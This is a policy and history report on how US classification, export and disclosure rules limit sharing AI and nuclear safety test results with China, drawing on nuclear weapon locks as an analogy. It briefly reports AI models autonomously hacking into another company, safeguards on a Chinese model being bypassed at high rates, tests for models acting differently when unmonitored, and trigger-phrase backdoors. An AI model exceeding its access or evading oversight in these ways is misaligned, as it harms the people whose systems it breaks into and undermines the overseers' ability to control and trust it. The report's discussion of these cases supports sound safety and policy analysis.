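Loral's reviewers gave some advice of this kind. Besides discussing the guidance unit, they raised serious concerns about safety at the launch site, where the crash had just destroyed a village. Better precautions there would have protected people on the ground and done very little to improve a missile. The reviewers put this advice in the same unlicensed report as the rest. The State Department might have approved the safety advice separately, but Loral never asked for that approval.

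## Classified testing of frontier and military AI

No American official reviewed Loral's report before it reached Beijing, so none had a chance to classify it. The government owns the armed forces' test results from the start, however, so officials can classify them under Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, which stayed in force through the changes of president in 2017, 2021 and 2025. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to run secret tests of commercial AI models' hacking abilities as well.

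### How a test result becomes secret

Most assurance work on military AI fits two of the eight subjects that the 2009 order lets officials classify: "military plans, weapons systems, or operations", and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems relating to national security. The second subject covers much more than weapons, including, for example, a report that outsiders can trick an intelligence agency's chatbot into revealing what analysts asked it. Officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how much damage its disclosure could do.

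The engineer who runs a test rarely decides whether the result is secret. A weapons program normally has a security classification guide, in which a senior official lists what is secret and at what level, and the staff apply it. A guide for the drone that mistakes ambulances for missile launchers might list the drone's existence as unclassified, its overall error rate as Confidential, and the conditions in which it fails as Secret. Because the guide is usually written before the trials, an unexpected failure can be secret as soon as an engineer writes it down. An engineer who thinks a particular flaw would be safe to share has to persuade someone with authority to change the guide.

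The order forbids officials to classify information just to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. The ban rarely helps anyone who wants to release a test record, because an embarrassing flaw in a weapon is usually also a vulnerability.

Facts that are harmless separately can also become secret when combined. Suppose an army announces twelve successful trials of a drone in a year and names the location of each. None of the announcements is secret, but a table of all twelve might show that the army has never tested the drone over snow. Under the order, officials may classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not, and if that connection meets the ordinary standard for secrecy. This complicates plans to share safety evidence in small pieces, because an official who approves the tenth piece has to consider what it reveals in combination with the other nine.

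### Release to another government

An official who wants to give a classified test record to another state needs approval under the National Disclosure Policy, which rests on a 1971 presidential memorandum. The Defense Department's directive sets five conditions. The release must be consistent with American foreign policy and with military security. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, and the United States must gain at least as much as it gives away. The release must contain no more than its purpose requires.

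Disclosure officers can approve releases within limits that depend on the country and the kind of information. Anything beyond those limits needs an exception from an interagency committee, whose members include the State Department and the armed services.

China might do quite well on the condition about protecting information, since its government is good at keeping secrets from third countries. The condition about military security is much harder to meet, because China's armed forces are among the main groups the United States hides its weapons' weaknesses from. A warning about a shared danger, such as a type of model that raises false alarms on early-warning data, could satisfy the condition about benefit to the United States, but it would also have to satisfy the other four.

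A 1999 law also bars the defense secretary from authorizing contacts with the Chinese armed forces that would create a national security risk through certain kinds of exposure, including the release of classified or restricted information and access to Defense Department laboratories. Congress exempted search and rescue and humanitarian work, but not weapons safety.

A president can still order a disclosure, since most of the classification system rests on presidential authority. A government-to-government exchange is therefore possible in principle, but an engineer's warning may have to pass through many levels of approval before it can be shared with Beijing.

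### The classified benchmark for frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how much a model could help a hacker. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the White House text, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed it after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

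The order also set up a voluntary framework in which participating developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. The order does not authorize any mandatory license for publishing a model.

Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment itself, and the government will tell them the result only "as appropriate". A company might therefore not know that the government considers its model dangerous. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company cannot refuse the label.

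The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. An official told The Next Web in early August that it was complete and that talks with industry were under way. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the official said that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft attended a meeting on August 4 to review it, and quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complaining of "secret, voluntary rules".

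The text of the White House testing framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company that has read the framework may know the answers, but a Chinese or British institute that wants to test an American model has to ask the company, which may not be free to reply.

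The benchmark measures how much a model can help a hacker. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this focus on hacking as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety toward protecting AI and computer systems from attack. Most alignment research falls outside the benchmark because it concerns whether a model does what its developers intend. Alignment and hacking overlap when a model hacks something on its own. Forlini reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. Explaining why they did it would be alignment research, and describing how they got in would reveal a lot about their hacking ability.

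Government testing can also leave the same weakness described in both a classified and an unclassified report. If the NSA finds that a model will write a working attack when a user phrases the request in a certain way, the finding belongs to the government, which can classify it. If the company's engineers find the same weakness on their own, their report generally stays unclassified. But an engineer who has read the NSA's finding may be afraid to discuss the company's report, because it would be hard to prove afterward which document the information came from. A careful company would keep some of its safety staff away from the classified results so that they can still talk to colleagues abroad.

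Many laboratory staff will be excluded from classified testing. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong forum post, includes the objection that most laboratory employees lack a security clearance and so cannot learn how the system works. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance. A Chinese researcher in California who may hear about a civilian model's failures over lunch could not read the government's classified report on the same model, even if the company received one.

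### What the government's testing center still publishes

Until 2026 the American government's most useful public tests of frontier models came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's NIST. CAISI also tested Anthropic's safeguards during the June dispute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 9 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order.

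Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on June 26 to ask that the center keep publishing its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

If the center did stop, it soon resumed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The center completed the assessment on July 8 and judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It later published preliminary results for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, with help from the UK AI Security Institute. On September 17 it assessed GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

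American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. In the Kimi K3 tests, according to NIST, evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The results give Chinese readers an estimate of the American models' hacking ability but do not show how their safeguards fail. In late 2024, by contrast, the center's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint reports on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's news list does not appear to include a report devoted to an American model since June 2026. This fits the reported instruction if officials meant it to cover only American models, but the center could also have chosen its subjects for other reasons. For example, tests of models that anyone can download may be easier to publish.

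An American company may need a license to send Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, a private report on its models' failures, but Zhipu can read public reports for free. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They wrote it to warn the public, but Zhipu's engineers could use the result to decide which safeguards to repair first.

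The center has also kept publishing methods. The federal government now calls AI "super intelligence", as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, and by October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On November 24 it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task, such as building a weapon. NIST is accepting public comments until February 22, 2027, but testers in China can already download the draft and use it on Chinese models.

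This division of labor may last. NIST's description of the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, assigns it to lead "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. But the office has been losing independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the office's senior officials would move to the White House. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Staff who work beside the people running the classified process may find it harder to publish, although the report did not say that publication would stop.

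### Tests that contain dangerous knowledge

A test of whether a model can help build a weapon is hard to share even if it is unclassified, because the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how companies test for biological risk. Evaluators ask a model to design a pathogen's genetic sequence and write matching laboratory instructions. They hold long conversations with it about planning an attack and have it engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also record how easily someone can get around its safeguards.

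The more worrying the result of such a test, the harder it is to share the evidence. The record may be harmless if the model does badly, but if it does well, the record could contain usable instructions for producing Nipah virus or the 1918 influenza strain, and proprietary information of that kind is on the Commerce Department's control list.

According to Just Security, export law defines controlled information by what it can do, whether it comes from an engineer, a photocopied blueprint or an AI model. The Law Reform Institute tested American models but did not reveal which categories of weapon it had asked about, to avoid giving others a guide. Readers can therefore learn that the problem exists, but nobody outside the institute can repeat the tests exactly.

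Evaluators also have reason to keep test questions private because a developer could train a model on published ones, on purpose or by accident, making the model seem more or less dangerous than it is. Evaluators in rival states who exchanged questions would face this problem even if both governments abolished every secrecy law.

Testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge comes under stricter law. The Atomic Energy Act classifies most information about nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data, which is secret even if no official has marked it. The government interprets the Act as covering even ideas that private citizens develop on their own, so it might also cover a correct weapon design that a model produces on a company's server. The company's testers could not be sure without asking a cleared expert whether the design was correct, and the expert's answer might also be secret. Energy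 Department policy bars cleared staff from commenting on the accuracy of nuclear weapon information in the press, because confirming or correcting a detail can reveal a secret.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, found a partial way around this. Anthropic put a version of its Claude model in a top-secret computing environment, where NNSA experts could question it freely. The NNSA then wrote a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology is heading toward weapons. The list was controlled but not classified, so Anthropic's engineers could use it without learning how to build a bomb.

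The engineers used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, such as students' questions about reactors or patients' questions about radiation treatment. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests. Anthropic also said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so that other developers could build similar filters.

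A Chinese developer can copy the general approach from the public announcement, but would need nuclear experts to write its own list of warning signs. China has such experts, and an American list would probably teach them little about building weapons. The list might still show which steps American experts consider most important, and a leaked copy would be more useful to a country or group without nuclear weapons. The US government therefore has a fair reason to keep the list private, but a weak reason to object if Chinese and American developers discuss how to turn a list into a filter.

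A similar arrangement might be possible for biological tests. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a license exception for sending controlled technology to a foreign government ministry or agency that is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefense or preventing the spread of weapons. A Chinese ministry could use the exception only if the two governments had such a program, and only for official purposes, so it would not cover a Chinese company.

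### Rules for military systems

The American rules for testing autonomous weapons are mostly public, unlike the test results. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat the system. A weapon should finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or request further instructions.

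U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Some systems are exempt, including ones that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under human supervision. If a weapon's behavior changes in service, for instance because its software has learned from new data, it must be tested again.

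A December 2024 Defense Department manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems is also public. It explains how to plan realistic trials for systems whose behavior is hard to predict. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 5, 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service.

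Chinese officials can therefore read what the United States requires of its weapons, and could adopt the same rules. They cannot easily find out which weapons went through the reviews, what score they needed to pass, or how often a system failed. "Appropriate" human judgment could mean that an operator studies each target for ten minutes or glances at a screen for ten seconds. The test plans and operating instructions specify which, but most of them are not public.

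### Could any of the military test record be released?

Suppose the military test record shows that a targeting system identified 960 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, that 31 of the 40 errors came at dusk, and that a strip of reflective tape on the roof could make it mistake a truck for a tank. The classification guide would probably make at least the last two facts secret. Any unclassified parts would still be technical data under the arms-export rules, and the defense secretary may lawfully withhold such data from the public. To give China the full record, officials would need to either declassify it or approve its release under the disclosure policy despite the 1999 law.

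A summary is more likely to be released. The Pentagon's operational test office already publishes annual reports on whether major weapons work, and for fiscal year 2021 it issued a fuller edition for government readers alongside the public one. Officials could write in a public summary that the system met its accuracy requirement and needs more work in poor light, but even mentioning poor light would give an enemy a hint. They would probably prefer to write that performance varied with conditions. That is true of nearly every AI system, so a Chinese reader would learn almost nothing from it.

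The testing method is easier to separate from the data. Officials could describe how they chose the 1,000 vehicles, counted errors, and decided when to stop a trial. The NIST draft on uplift shows that a government can publish this sort of guidance without any results. Officials would still have to remove some parts, such as a list of every trick the testers tried, because it would reveal which Chinese countermeasures the army expects and which ones it has not thought of. Once officials approve the remaining text for public release, anyone can read it, but an American would still need a license to help Chinese engineers apply it to a weapon.

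Releasing only a pass or fail, without details, can still reveal sensitive information. An enemy would learn from a fail that the weapon has a serious weakness, and officials could not hide this by announcing only the passes, because readers would soon notice which weapons were missing. Outsiders could also infer the standard from repeated results. If they learned that models scoring 40 and 55 on a public hacking test were below the NSA's threshold and that models scoring 60 and 80 were above it, they would know roughly where the secret threshold was, as long as the public test measured about the same thing as the secret one.

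A pass is also of little use to a rival who does not know what the weapon had to do, because a system can pass by performing well or because the army set a low standard. The method is therefore the most promising of the three options to release. It exposes less about a particular weapon than a frank summary would, and Chinese engineers can check whether it works by trying it themselves.

### The case for secrecy and its cost

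The argument for secrecy is strong when a record explains how to make a weapon fail. If the truck with reflective tape fools one drone, it will probably fool every drone that runs the same model. Researchers have often found that an image designed to fool one model also fools others that were trained separately, so the trick may work on the next version too. An army can update a whole fleet's software quickly, which makes an old list of failures less dangerous than an old list of weak points in a ship's armor. But it first has to find a fix that works, and an enemy could use the list until then.

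The argument is weaker for failures that an enemy would not want to cause. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist because its satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches. An American who knew about this flaw would have had good reason to want it fixed. An attacker could in theory cause false alarms so that operators learn to ignore real ones, but this would be an extremely risky way to start a war. A government could reasonably protect details of how a system misses real missiles while being much more open about why it reports nonexistent ones. However, engineers often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a full explanation of the false alarms may reveal how weak a signal must be for the system to ignore it.

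Secrecy also makes a country's safety claims hard to believe. If an American general told China that a targeting system had passed its tests, nobody in Beijing could check, and a general whose system did not work might say the same thing. Chinese planners would be wise to ignore the claim. If they assume that the system is dangerous, they may put their own forces on higher alert or rush a similar system into service, and careful American testing will have done nothing to reassure them. Washington has the same problem with Chinese claims it cannot inspect.

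Within the United States, secrecy can let mistakes go uncorrected. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. The Congressional Research Service adds that gathering sensitive details of many companies' models in government systems creates an attractive target for hackers, so the secret process could expose the information it is meant to protect.

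Independent assessors would make the American government's conclusions more reliable but would do little to persuade China. Their staff would be Americans with security clearances who work under government contracts and could not show anyone else the evidence.

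## Nuclear weapon locks: sharing a classified safety device

American nuclear weapons contain a lock whose detailed design is secret, and since the 1960s American officials have often wanted other nuclear states to have one too. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The soldiers who look after the weapon normally receive the code only with an authorized order, so a rogue officer or a thief could not easily set it off.

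In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many were on allied territory, and Congress worried that an ally might use one without American permission. Some American commanders resisted, because a faulty lock or a missing code could leave them without weapons in a war. Bruce Blair, a nuclear safety expert, later said that the Air Force had dealt with this worry by setting the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which would have defeated the purpose of the locks. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman.

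Some early locks were little more than three-number combination locks. A thief with enough time could remove a lock mounted on the outside of a weapon, so later designers put it deep inside, among the weapon's working parts. Newer locks also shut down after several wrong codes, and some disable the weapon as well. The idea is simple, but detailed drawings of a modern lock would reveal a good deal about the warhead around it.

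The United States had a reason to help the Soviet Union lock its nuclear weapons, because a missile launched without Moscow's permission would have killed as many Americans as one launched on its orders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes this approach as keeping competitors safer in order to be safer oneself. However, locks can also encourage a country to disperse its weapons. They allowed the United States to place more of its weapons across Europe, and a rival that trusted its locks might also disperse more of its own.

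### Hints to Moscow

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Defense Department's general counsel, John McNaughton, spoke publicly about the locks at an arms control symposium in Michigan. American officials also raised the idea privately with their Soviet counterparts. Bucknall and colleagues say the United States shared basic designs.

The Atomic Energy Act prevented officials from going much further. It lets a president give Restricted Data to another country for defense purposes only after deciding that this is not an unreasonable risk, and only if the country is making "substantial and material contributions to the mutual defense and security". The Soviet Union could not qualify because it was the country that the United States and its allies were defending themselves against. Officials could still explain what a lock did and why they wanted one, as long as they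 left out how to build it into a warhead.

Even that much was useful, because Soviet engineers learned that a coded lock was practical, and Soviet leaders learned that the American armed forces had accepted one despite fearing it could leave them unable to fire their weapons.

The Soviet Union developed a similar system. After it broke up in 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile on its territory but could not operate the weapons, because Russia controlled the locks and the command system. It is much less certain that American hints led to the Soviet locks. Some accounts date the American offer to 1971, when the two governments also signed an agreement to keep improving their safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop generals from acting alone, and might have ordered locks without American encouragement.

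### Commenting on French designs

Declassified documents suggest that the legal trick Americans used to help France in the early 1970s was meant for warheads, and that the two countries discussed safety in separate talks that stayed within the law. The trick is often said to have been for locks.

In November 1971 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, wrote to Jean Blancard, a senior French armaments official, about which safety procedures and systems the two countries could discuss. The letter, which Rogers (1971) transmitted in *Cable from William P. Rogers to American Embassy Paris*, ruled out Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. Formerly Restricted Data mostly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where a country stores them, and the government may not share it with foreigners any more freely than Restricted Data, despite its name. After two conferences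 on safety, Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, reported in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird to President Nixon* that there had been no substantial problems in keeping to the limits and that he thought both sides had found the exchange useful.

Foster described some of the results when the French defense minister, Robert Galley, secretly visited California in August 1973. The Americans had helped French engineers with unreliable gyroscopes, corroding gas tanks, and the danger that a missile might launch by accident inside a submarine. Foster did not mention coded locks. Much of this advice made the missiles both safer and more reliable, which the United States did not mind because France was an ally.

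At the same meeting, national security adviser Henry Kissinger suggested a way to help the French with subjects that Americans could not legally explain. The American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, quotes him telling Galley that "we can critique what you are doing". The French could present three possibilities, and the Americans could say which were wrong or too complicated. Officials called this "negative guidance". Kissinger explained that the administration needed an arrangement it could defend at home.

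Galley was enthusiastic. At a meeting with Defense Secretary James Schlesinger the next month, he offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data in return for comments. France had three approaches to the first stage of its warhead and wanted help choosing one. Schlesinger thought negative guidance was probably lawful but called it "a delicate matter". He considered the Atomic Energy Act a bigger problem than the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose limits on helping France seemed unclear to him. Scowcroft (1973), in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, told Kissinger that the Defense Department did not want to proceed without a formal presidential decision.

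The law distinguishes between commenting and explaining, but there is little practical difference. If a team has three designs and an expert rejects two, the team learns as much about which to build as if the expert had pointed to the third. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from a million. But the French could benefit only because they already had good designs. Galley made the same point when he told Schlesinger that France would not ask how to design a warhead if it had never designed one.

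It is unclear how much of this guidance the French received. According to a September 1973 memo in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, Foster had agreed to provide it for the warhead's trigger in mid-October, but officials postponed the October meeting, according to Scowcroft's note. The National Security Archive, a research group that published many of the documents, could not tell when the guidance became available, according to its announcement in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 26. maj 2011* (2011).

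By 1975 the White House was more careful. The French had sent a long list of requests, including help with warhead design and permission to test their devices in Nevada. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* advised President Gerald Ford to avoid subjects that needed Congress's approval under the Atomic Energy Act. Ford agreed. Kissinger's directive, *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, then extended the safety talks to underground testing and allowed officials to share information classified up to Secret, but no Restricted Data. It also required them to tell the congressional committee on atomic energy about the program.

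The public learned of the help in 1989, when the Princeton professor Richard Ullman published an article about it in *Foreign Policy*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* quotes Ullman as saying that the cooperation "almost certainly has violated U.S. law", although he conceded that most exchanges had avoided weapon design. The government replied that all the cooperation had been consistent with the Atomic Energy Act, citing a 1961 agreement with France on sharing some classified information and a 1985 amendment that covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear activities.

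The government's answer is fairly convincing for the safety talks, because officials had kept Restricted Data out of them, but less so for any comments on warheads. The Dutch magazine De Gids pointed out in 1989 that the 1961 agreement was identical to ones with countries such as West Germany and the Netherlands, and did not provide for sharing secret weapon data. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais writes in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* that Washington may have violated the spirit and at times the letter of the law, and that the 1985 amendment brought the cooperation into compliance.

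France says its weapons now need codes. Pelopidas (2019), in *France*, quotes Tertrais's claim that nobody can physically detonate a French weapon without one. But Pelopidas warns that outsiders can hardly check such claims, because the people making them have a duty to protect the system's reputation and a 2008 law lets the government keep nuclear weapons documents secret forever. The declassified American documents do not show that the safety talks led to the French codes.

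### Pakistan after 2001

The September 2001 attacks made American officials worry that terrorists, or soldiers sympathetic to them, might get hold of a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* lists suggested forms of help, from "guards and gates" around nuclear sites to locks on the weapons. Pakistan had weaker conventional forces than India and was willing to use nuclear weapons first, so it had strong reasons to keep them near the front, where they would be harder to guard.

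President George W. Bush's administration debated sharing the locks with Pakistan and decided that the law did not allow it, according to a *New York Times* investigation by David Sanger and William Broad quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). Weeks after the September 11 attacks, a U.S. official had already told the Arms Control Association (2001) that domestic and international law could limit the kind of nuclear help Washington gave Pakistan.

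The domestic obstacle was again the Atomic Energy Act. The international one was the NPT, under which the United States promised not to help any "non-nuclear-weapon state" make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that tested a nuclear device before 1967. France tested one in 1960, but Pakistan did not until 1998, so it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

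A lawyer could argue that a lock helps a country control a bomb it already has rather than make one. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought preventing unauthorized use was most important, whether the weapons belonged to India, Pakistan, China or Iran. The opposing argument is that a modern lock has to fit inside the warhead, so American engineers could hardly install one without helping to redesign the weapon. A reliable lock might also make Pakistan more willing to send assembled weapons to the front. Agnew's argument seems strong for sharing general advice about locks but much weaker for putting an American device inside a Pakistani warhead.

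Pakistan did not want such a device anyway, because its officials suspected that American technology could contain a secret "kill switch" that would let Washington turn the weapons off. The fear was reasonable, since Ukraine had recently held thousands of weapons that it could not operate because another country controlled the locks. Seeing the complete design might have reassured Pakistani engineers, but the United States was not allowed to show it to them.

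The United States instead spent about $100 million on helicopters, night-vision equipment, nuclear detectors and training for guards. Pakistan reorganized its nuclear command and introduced new programs to screen personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2010). American officials believed Pakistan had also developed its own coded locks. If so, it got the safety benefit without American hardware, although outsiders do not know how well its locks work.

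### When engineers need to work together

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, to efforts to share it with China. Some of these efforts failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use nuclear history to think about AI, Ding found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most.

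A complicated safety device is hard to share through a speech or a sketch. The recipient's engineers have to fit it to their own weapon, and the donor can answer their questions only by knowing something about that weapon. Ding argues that the engineers need to cooperate closely and trust each other, since each side risks revealing secrets. A simple device requires much less contact.

The hints to Moscow fit this explanation, because early locks were simple and the two governments barely trusted each other. When China asked for help with locks in the early 1990s, the technology was more complex, and the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American weapons. The French case mostly concerned missiles and warheads rather than locks, but it also fits fairly well, because the engineers met repeatedly and the French were willing to show their own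 designs.

Pakistan is a less useful test because the technology was complex, the two sides distrusted each other, and the law prohibited the transfer. Any one of these might have stopped it. The law could also explain part of Ding's pattern. Secrecy rules tend to allow people to share general ideas but not detailed designs, which a recipient needs mainly for complex devices. The simple lock may have reached Moscow partly because officials were allowed to talk about it.

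Regular meetings between engineers should help if distrust is the main obstacle to sharing, but even engineers who trust each other completely will need permission if the main obstacle is the law. A 1994 US-Russian agreement on sharing information about warhead safety addressed the legal problem directly.

### What the locks suggest about alignment

RAND draws two lessons from the locks for American dealings with China on AI. First, a history of contact between experts can make cooperation possible later. Second, the United States should be careful not to improve China's AI while making it safer, so it may be wiser to discuss risk management or incident reporting than technical subjects. These lessons conflict to some extent, because officials who spend years discussing incident reporting will get to know each other, but their engineers may still not trust each other enough to work on a difficult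 technical problem.

Some alignment ideas resemble the early locks. An American could tell a Chinese developer to test whether a model behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it. The developer could design such a test for its own model without seeing an American test. The published method from the four sample items provides more than an idea, because it includes working code.

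Other techniques depend on skills that are hard to write down. A paper can explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, but a team also has to write clear instructions for the people who compare answers, and it has to notice when the model is learning to please those people instead of answering correctly. Engineers learn much of this by making mistakes. If Ding is right, a Chinese team would learn more from a month working with experienced colleagues than from another paper. To check an interpretability finding about a closed model, the team would also need access to the weights.

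*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* suggests that Ding's cases could help people judge proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". How much sharing such a lock would reveal would depend on where the lock was. A program that refuses to start a military model without a code could run outside the model, so its designers could explain it without revealing much about the model. A safeguard that engineers train into the model's weights is more like a lock buried in a warhead. An American company might have to hand over the weights to let Chinese engineers examine the safeguard fully.

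Negative guidance could also work for alignment. Suppose a Chinese company has three explanations for why its chatbot hides mistakes, and an American researcher says that two of them are probably wrong. The researcher would not have to share any code or describe any American model. But the company would have to reveal its own failure first, as Galley offered to do with French atomic data, and it might not want to show an American competitor its worst results.

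If the model helped aim a missile, the same advice would probably be a defense service, like the Loral review, which was close to negative guidance. Kissinger was acting for the president and advising an ally. A researcher at a private company who wanted to comment on a Chinese targeting system would have neither advantage.

Locks were in some ways easier to share than alignment methods, because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas training on human feedback has made models more useful as well as safer. But most alignment research has never been secret, and Chinese engineers can read published code line by line before they use it. A Chinese army worried about a kill switch would therefore be better off with the method than with a finished American model, which its developers could have trained to misbehave only when a particular phrase appears in its input.

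## American weapons laboratories' exchanges with Russia and China in the 1990s

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had thousands of surplus warheads to move and dismantle, and very little money to do it. In December 1992, Russian specialists who had come to New Mexico to discuss storing nuclear material asked to talk separately about dismantling warheads. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects participants' memories of the exchanges that followed. Paul White of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory recalled the Russians saying that dismantlement was on schedule but that some cooperation might help.

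While the American laboratories waited for Washington to respond, Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, set aside $1 million to start joint work. The State Department let the laboratories hold seminars. By the end of September 1993 they had 40 projects underway with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total, on subjects such as accident-resistant shipping containers. Both sides treated this as a stopgap until their governments could agree on rules for discussing the warheads themselves.

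### An agreement without secrets

U.S. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary and Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, signed the *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994) in Moscow on December 16. The agreement took effect the following June. It allowed engineers to discuss how to keep warheads and their materials safe during dismantlement, and how to protect warheads by "external means", such as better containers. They could also assess what was already public about warhead design and recommend criteria for what should be published.

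The Atomic Energy Act bars the government from exchanging Restricted Data with other countries except in the ways it lists, according to the U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission*. The mutual-defense condition that had excluded the Soviet Union also excluded Russia. In October 1994, ten weeks before the signing in Moscow, Congress added an exception without that condition. The exception covers keeping track of weapons and weapons material, verifying a treaty, and setting international standards for what to classify, according to the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*. The president must first find that sharing the data will promote both countries' security without unreasonable risk, and the two countries need a formal nuclear cooperation agreement.

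The December agreement does not appear to have relied on this new exception. Its text cites no section of the Act, and Article 6 allows the two sides to exchange "only unclassified technical information". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the government can share nuclear-related information without a nuclear cooperation agreement unless it is Restricted Data. The negotiators had therefore avoided the Act's main obstacle by excluding classified information.

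Export controls still applied, because the agreement required each side to follow its own laws. After a meeting with O'Leary, Mikhailov believed that the United States would provide modern high-speed computers. The State and Commerce Departments prohibited their export. A senior Energy Department official failed to get the decision reversed, and the Russians resented it for years.

A joint committee of the American energy and defense departments and their Russian counterparts approved the program of exchanges. It decided everything by consensus, so any of the four agencies could block a topic. The committee also wrote the procedures for sending information.

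Some of the information the engineers exchanged was unclassified but not meant for the public. Either side could mark such information "sensitive", which required the recipient to limit who saw it and not to give it to a third party without consent. At Hecker's roundtable, Olga Vorontsova, of the Russian weapons institute in Sarov, described three kinds of information: what the two sides could never exchange, what only American and Russian specialists could see, and what anyone could have.

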